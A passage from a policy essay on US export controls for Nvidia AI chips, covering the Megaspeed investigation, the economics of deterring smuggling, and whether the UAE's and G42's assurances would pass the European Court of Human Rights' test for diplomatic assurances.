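In its investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company with about 50,000 Nvidia chips unaccounted for, BIS looked for a breach but, according to some of its own people, met obstacles. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), issued on November 16, gives the official account. BIS opened the case in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead.

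A week earlier, the New York Times had published a less flattering account, which YAC News summarizes along with other press reports in *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel called Kessler in 2025. Some weeks later, investigators were told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, and there was also an order not to name Megaspeed in outside communications. The Justice Department later asked the investigators to pause and took over the case.

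The order of events does not prove that the call led to the instruction, or that the instruction changed anything. An official said that Kessler had told the agents to handle the case by the book, and Nvidia says its lawyer was offering information and trying to help stop illegal shipments. Investigators also commonly pause when prosecutors take over a criminal case. But the two departments did not address the reported instruction in their joint statement, and it is odd to make investigators go through a political appointee to contact a witness whose customer they are investigating.

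The complaint goes beyond this case. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quotes one source as saying that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce", and reports that department investigators turned to the FBI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, is due to testify about Nvidia on December 17. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports no public charges as of December 1, nearly a year and a half after the visit.

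If the insiders are right, it helps that more than one agency could pursue the case. The facts about Agiza came out only through lawyers and a television program.

### When keeping the promise pays

A buyer who cares only about money will keep a promise if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that a breach leads to a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *G* is the gain from breaking the promise. The left-hand side is the average cost of a breach.

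In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay a penalty of about $252 million over unlicensed shipments. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that this was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. As for the gain from a breach, the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that dealers in China were selling servers with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips for about 50 percent more than they cost in the United States.

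Breaking a promise about $100 worth of chips would therefore bring in about $50, and the largest fine would be $200.

| Chance that a breach leads to the maximum fine | Average fine per $100 of chips | Gain per $100 of chips | Does the fine deter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | $10 | $50 | No |
| 10 percent | $20 | $50 | No |
| 25 percent | $50 | $50 | Break-even |
| 50 percent | $100 | $50 | Yes |

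Epoch AI guessed that about a quarter of chip smuggling is detected. At that rate, smugglers would break even on average if every detected scheme drew the maximum fine. But Epoch AI counted a scheme as detected if journalists or prosecutors had described it, and many of those schemes have not led to any penalty. If one detected scheme in five drew the maximum fine, 5 percent of all schemes would be fined, and the average fine across all schemes would be a fifth of the gain.

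Once the smuggler's own costs are counted, a smaller chance of a fine can wipe out the profit. If forged papers, warehouses and middlemen took $30 of the $50, a 10 percent chance of the maximum fine would cancel out the rest on average. The smuggler may also lose the goods. Someone who pays $100 for chips and hopes to sell them for $150 loses money on average if agents seize more than a third of the shipments, even if nobody is ever fined.

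The totals suggest that fines are too small. If smugglers brought in only 211,000 chips over 2024 and 2025, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and each was worth $27,000, a 50 percent premium would come to about $2.8 billion, or $1.4 billion a year. BIS's 2025 penalties for exports of every kind totaled $324 million, less than a quarter of that annual premium.

The formula also assumes that the buyer has something to lose. The supposed real estate company in Tampa could not have paid a fine of twice the value of its chips, so a larger fine would not have deterred whoever was behind it. The market premium also does not measure what the chips are worth to an army that cannot buy them legally. For such a buyer, *G* may be so large that no realistic fine would deter it, and the sending government would have to refuse the sale or physically stop the diversion.

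### Which penalties governments and sellers have used

A sending government can fine a company, prosecute the people involved or blacklist the buyer. Either the government or the seller can also end supply. Enforcement on AI chips has been uneven.

| Sanction | Use so far | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine | None of the three large BIS penalties that Miller & Chevalier describe concerned AI chips | A shell company cannot pay |
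| Prosecution | At least six cases, with guilty pleas from Alan Hsu, his company and Willy Sun | Companies and people abroad are hard to reach |
| Blacklisting | 143 additions in 2025 for all reasons, none in the first half of 2026 | The owners can set up a new company |
| Ending supply | Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 | It comes after the chips have gone |

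BIS can impose heavy fines. Besides the Applied Materials case, Miller & Chevalier describe that of Cadence, an American company that sold chip-design tools to an alias of a blacklisted Chinese military university and paid $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures. Bosch, the German engineering company, reported its own violations and paid about $36 million over sensors and software for Huawei. These large companies have a strong reason to check their customers because they have reputations and American business to protect, but few of the firms accused of smuggling AI chips resemble them.

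The United States has used prosecution more than any other sanction over AI chips. Prosecution gives individuals an added reason to comply, since conspirators risk prison as well as money. But the threat applies mainly to people whom American agents can arrest, and the United States has not prosecuted Company-1.

The first H200 approvals came during the blacklist's quiet half-year. BIS's rule covering companies that are at least half owned by blacklisted ones is also still on hold. Miller & Chevalier attribute the first postponement to trade negotiations with China. The published findings do not show who owns how much of New Matrix, so the rule might not have covered it. But the United States suspended a check on Chinese companies' hidden ownership as part of a bargain with China's government, and that should worry anyone relying on those companies' assurances.

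Ending supply is probably the strongest sanction against a company that wants to keep buying. A cloud provider might gain $10 million by diverting $20 million worth of chips, but lose $200 million in future profits if Nvidia and BIS cut it off. A chance of detection just above 5 percent would then deter it, compared with 25 percent if it faced only the maximum fine. A court cannot threaten a similar loss to a state that mistreats a single deportee, because the sending state may have nobody else to send.

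The threat of losing access is a weak deterrent for the approved H200 buyers, because Beijing is already keeping most of the chips out of China. A buyer that expects Beijing or a policy change in Washington to cut off its supply gives up little by breaking its promise now.

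## A government's promise put through the courts' test: the United Arab Emirates

The buyers in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases were private companies that no government had vouched for. The nearest thing to a diplomatic assurance in the chip trade comes from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its government has told the United States that Emirati companies will protect American AI chips, and in July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licenses for some of them.

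### From Huawei to Nvidia

The main Emirati buyer is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Middle East Eye reports that its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, the country's national security adviser. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, used to run a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati firm accused of serious privacy breaches. According to The Washington Institute, he made a deal between that subsidiary and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, just before G42 was founded.

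Huawei also supplied G42's technology infrastructure. In November 2023, Fortune (2023) relayed a New York Times report that the Biden administration was pressing G42 to break with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and that the CIA had written a classified report on Xiao. Within weeks, G42 announced it would replace its Chinese hardware suppliers with American ones. Fortune (2023) quoted Xiao as saying in an interview, "We cannot work with both sides."

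Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was not satisfied. In January 2024 he asked the commerce secretary to consider blacklisting G42, according to the committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024). He warned in the letter that G42 might divert American technology to its affiliates in China. G42 replied that partnerships with Chinese companies were "standard practice" among global technology firms, Space War reported. The Commerce Department did not blacklist the company.

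In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, under what Microsoft (2024) called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The parties to the agreement are the two companies, not their governments, though the companies developed it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. The Biden administration had "largely orchestrated" the investment, according to a New York Times report quoted in GZERO Media's *Biden, Microsoft and the United Arab Emirates*. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed the deal because it had pushed out Huawei.

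The two governments made their own agreement in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the agreement's centerpiece, a data-center campus that G42 will build and operate with American companies and that will eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power.

In November 2025 Commerce allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about those requirements that day. BIS may therefore have approved the sales before settling the terms.

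Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* estimates that 35,000 chips are enough for a 100-megawatt data center. At that ratio, the full campus would need about 1.75 million. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador confirmed that a first batch had arrived, but nobody has published how many chips it contained.

BIS then removed the license requirement for selected buyers, in a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists these buyers: Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces; G42 and its cloud business, Core42; and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies in the UAE still need a license. The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 unless they become American companies first.

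Commerce's reasons were mostly about the alliance. According to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), it cited the UAE's "key role" in the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February, and its investment in the United States. It also praised the country's export controls. An ally's help in a war is weak evidence about who will use the chips, though it may be a good reason to reward the ally.

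The campus is still at an early stage. In late October 2026, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, its first large cluster, were only expected to start operating that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

### Which terms are public

| Commitment | Public | Not public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G42's agreement with Microsoft (2024) | The parties and the subjects, which include cybersecurity, export controls and data protection | The wording, and what happens after a breach |
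| US-UAE partnership (2025) | Its aims and the size of the campus | Any detailed security undertakings |
| Chip licenses (2025) | The maximum quantity | The security and reporting requirements |
| G42's system for tracking chip use | General descriptions by officials and the embassy | Test results |
| July 2026 rule | The full text | How BIS will decide whether G42 has become an American company |
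| Deliveries | That a first batch arrived | The number of chips, and the result of any inspection |

The July rule makes some of the secret terms less important, because license conditions don't bind a buyer that no longer needs a license. According to Just Security, those conditions had also limited Chinese companies' remote access to data centers in the UAE. The remote-access rule of November 19 seems to restore part of that limit, since it applies to data centers abroad generally.

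### The eleven factors

Suppose Commerce had to defend the Emirati promise before judges who used the European Court of Human Rights' test for assurances about detainees. They would first ask whether conditions in the UAE are too bad for any assurance to count. They clearly are not, but BIS evidently sees some risk, because it kept the license requirement for every Emirati company it had not approved. The judges would then apply the court's eleven factors, which I have adapted to chips.

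1. Have the judges seen the terms? Only some of them. Secrecy alone would not sink the promise. In Abu Qatada's case the British tribunal heard some evidence in secret, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted this because security-cleared lawyers had tested it for him and it covered only general matters. But the memorandum with Jordan was itself public, whereas in the Emirati case much of the promise is secret. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urges Commerce to publish the license requirements.

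2. Are the terms specific? They are specific about who may receive chips but not about what the recipients must do. Every end user has to be on the approved list, but BIS has not usually treated a customer who rents a chip over a network as receiving it. The list may therefore not settle who can rent computing power from G42. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments in return for the July rule.

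3. Can the person who gave the promise bind those who must keep it? Yes, at least for G42. Its chairman is also the national security adviser, so the state and the company can hardly disagree about what they agreed to. In this respect the promise is stronger than a trading company's. The drawback is that nobody inside G42 is likely to resist if the state changes its mind.

4. Will others in the country abide by it? Unknown. The approval does not extend to contractors of the Emirati government or to state-owned companies that BIS has not named. G42's 2023 promise to drop Chinese suppliers did not cover other Emirati companies. BIS itself acknowledges that smuggling networks could exploit the country's busy ports and airports.

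5. Would a breach be illegal there? Partly. The UAE has its own export controls, which might cover shipping chips on to China. Renting computing power to a Chinese company in Abu Dhabi probably breaks no Emirati law, and the renter would still have an interest in hiding it from Washington.

6. Has the UAE joined the same legal system? No. The court asks whether a state belongs to the European Convention, whose members answer to a common court. The nearest equivalents for chips are four international groups that coordinate export controls, and BIS's own country table does not list the UAE as a member of any of them. In January 2026 it signed the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led initiative on supply chains and economic security, but that has no court either.

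7. Are relations strong, and has the UAE kept similar promises? Relations are very strong, and the record on other technology is good. The embassy points to a 2009 agreement on nuclear energy and to an Emirati fund's long investment in GlobalFoundries, which makes chips for the American military. The nuclear agreement is the better precedent, but international inspectors check nuclear sites under binding rules, and no comparable right appears in the public terms for chips.

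8. Can anyone check? In part, but much of the checking depends on G42. BIS has an officer in the UAE. G42 is also piloting what it calls a common operating picture, which uses cryptography to track the work its chips do and to show American officials that nobody unauthorized is using them. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called it "incredibly positive", but also "a voluntary framework". If it works as described, it would check use as well as location, which hardly any other method does. Nobody has published an independent test. Nvidia's new requirement that foreign neoclouds install its tracking software may help, since Microsoft's Brad Smith described G42 as an "international neocloud enterprise" in Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE’s digital future with major data centre expansion*.

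9. Would the UAE investigate a breach and punish those responsible? Unknown, and doubtful in G42's case. BIS says it works closely with Emirati authorities against smuggling. But Emirati investigators who suspected G42 would have to pursue a company that the national security adviser chairs.

10. Has this buyer mishandled sensitive technology before? Allegedly. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 gave technology to Huawei, which helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) argues that the report should slow American AI exports to the Gulf. The sources were anonymous, and the alleged transfer came before G42's 2023 promise to drop Chinese suppliers, so it would not be a breach of that promise. It would still be a serious mark against the company, much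 as Abu Qatada's earlier torture counted against Jordan.

11. Have American courts examined the promise? No. Members of Congress have asked questions, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the July rule, but neither is a substitute for cross-examining witnesses.

Judges applying this test would probably reject the current promise for G42. It does well on authority and on relations between the two governments, but its terms are largely hidden, the checking is voluntary, and the buyer's history is disputed. Commerce might be able to fix some of these weaknesses by showing a court the license conditions and the tracking data.

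The best argument for trusting the UAE anyway is that it has a lot to lose. Its plans depend on about 1.75 million chips, and before July, Commerce had licensed G42 to buy only 35,000, or 2 percent of that total. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes the Gulf's AI plans as a huge bet on Nvidia. The UAE would be foolish to risk its supply to help Huawei. But as a wartime ally, it has some reason to expect leniency if Washington discovers a breach.

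Washington's motives are also open to question. According to Just Security, Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy. MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor, used that company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that the July rule promises MGX favorable treatment when it applies for licenses. These ties don't prove that money influenced the rule, but they do mean that an outsider can't treat Washington's confidence in the UAE as independent evidence.

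### When Americans run the machines

The eight American companies on the list require much less trust. When Microsoft or OpenAI runs servers in Abu Dhabi, its own staff decide who gets an account and can close one at once. The United States can also prosecute the company and its managers. This is roughly as if Britain had sent Abu Qatada to a Jordanian prison staffed by British officers. Jordan's promise would still have mattered, but mainly for what its police might do from outside the prison.

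OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate Stargate UAE, which G42 is building. Having American companies run it would not remove every risk. An operator can be fooled by a customer that fronts for a Chinese company, and Microsoft did not know what an Israeli intelligence unit was storing on its servers. The Emirati government also has power over the building, its electricity and anyone who works there.

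The exemption for the Emirati government, including its armed forces, has no such safeguard, and neither does the one for G42 in the data centers it runs itself. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a company "mostly owned by U.S. investors". This would make it easier for American courts to reach G42's owners and records, but would not by itself change who runs the machines or controls access to the building. The July rule also does not define what counts as an American company.

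Even an operator that keeps its promises and accounts for all its chips can lose them in an attack. Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March, after Iranian attacks on data centers there.

### Where the comparison is weak

The European Court of Human Rights protects the person a government sends away, whereas an export control protects the country that sends the goods. In principle, that country should be more careful, since it has more reason to worry about its own security than about a deportee it wants to be rid of. But the harm from diverted chips is uncertain and may come years later, while the sales, investment and diplomatic favor come now, so an official may be just as reluctant to hear about a breach.

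Nobody affected by a chip export is in the position of Abu Qatada, who could challenge his own deportation in court. Sweden's failures over Agiza came to light because he had a lawyer and could go to a UN committee, and British courts forced ministers to disclose what they knew about Afghan prisons. The UAE may also use chips in ways that harm people without breaking any promise to Washington, such as surveillance of its own residents, and those people have no say either.

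American courts would rarely hear such a case anyway. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's export control decisions from the law under which people normally sue federal agencies, although constitutional claims remain possible. The same section allowed BIS to issue the July rule without first asking for public comment. The exemption is understandable, since licensing involves secret intelligence and quick decisions, but without a court, no outsider can make the government show why it believed a promise.

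The most important difference is that the ban on torture is absolute, while a chip regulator has to weigh gains and losses and may tolerate some leakage. If G42's campus reached 1.75 million chips and Chinese companies got hold of 1 percent of them, they would have 17,500 chips, less than a tenth of the lowest figure in Epoch AI's range for smuggling into China in 2024 and 2025. A government might accept that to keep Huawei out of the Gulf. If Chinese companies secretly used 10 percent, the number would be 175,000, which is close to Epoch AI's lowest figure, and the chips would be more powerful than many of the smuggled ones.

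A "real risk" test would block both sales, because some leakage from a project that large is almost certain. It would be more useful to ask how many chips could leak before anyone noticed, and how much harm they could do. Strong checks would still be necessary, because nobody can decide that a loss is tolerable without some idea of its size.

### Where chips are easier than people

Fear kept some prisoners from telling visitors about torture. Chip inspections don't rely on such testimony, because an inspector can pick chips at random and authenticate them. If a chip is missing, however, a buyer in a war zone can say that an attack destroyed it, so BIS would need to see the wreckage or what remains of the serial numbers.

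The sender also keeps more power after delivery. Chips break, their software needs updates, and newer chips make them less competitive within a few years, so G42 will need Nvidia for as long as it wants to stay near the frontier. But this power is weaker once a chip reaches China, because a smuggler can keep using it for years without official support.

### Which factors carry over

| Factor in the court's list | What happens to it for chips |
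| --- | --- |
| 1. Disclosure of the terms | Survives, but a security-cleared reviewer would have to replace the court |
| 2. Specific terms | Survives, and the terms must cover remote users |
| 3. Authority to bind | Survives, with more attention to who owns the buyer |
| 4. Compliance by local authorities | Survives as a question about resellers, contractors and cloud customers |
| 5. Legality of the treatment | Changes to whether local law forbids diversion or could compel it |
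| 6. Membership of the European Convention | Falls away |
| 7. Relations and record | Survives, but friendship deserves less weight because it can make the sender lenient |
| 8. Verification | Survives and should count for more, since chips are easier to check than prisoners |
| 9. Protection against torture | Changes to whether the state would investigate diversion, even by companies it controls |
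| 10. Earlier ill-treatment of the person | Changes to the buyer's own record with sensitive technology |
| 11. Scrutiny by the sender's courts | Changes to scrutiny by an inspector general or a congressional committee, since courts are mostly unavailable |

For chips, the court's list should also include who operates the machines and what the sender can still withhold. The first matters more for the UAE than several of the original factors. BIS kept some power to withhold in the July rule, because G42's approval will lapse on April 6, 2027 without anyone having to prove a breach. If G42 is not an American company by then, it must apply again. The commerce secretary will decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and could ask for published terms and independent inspections before agreeing.
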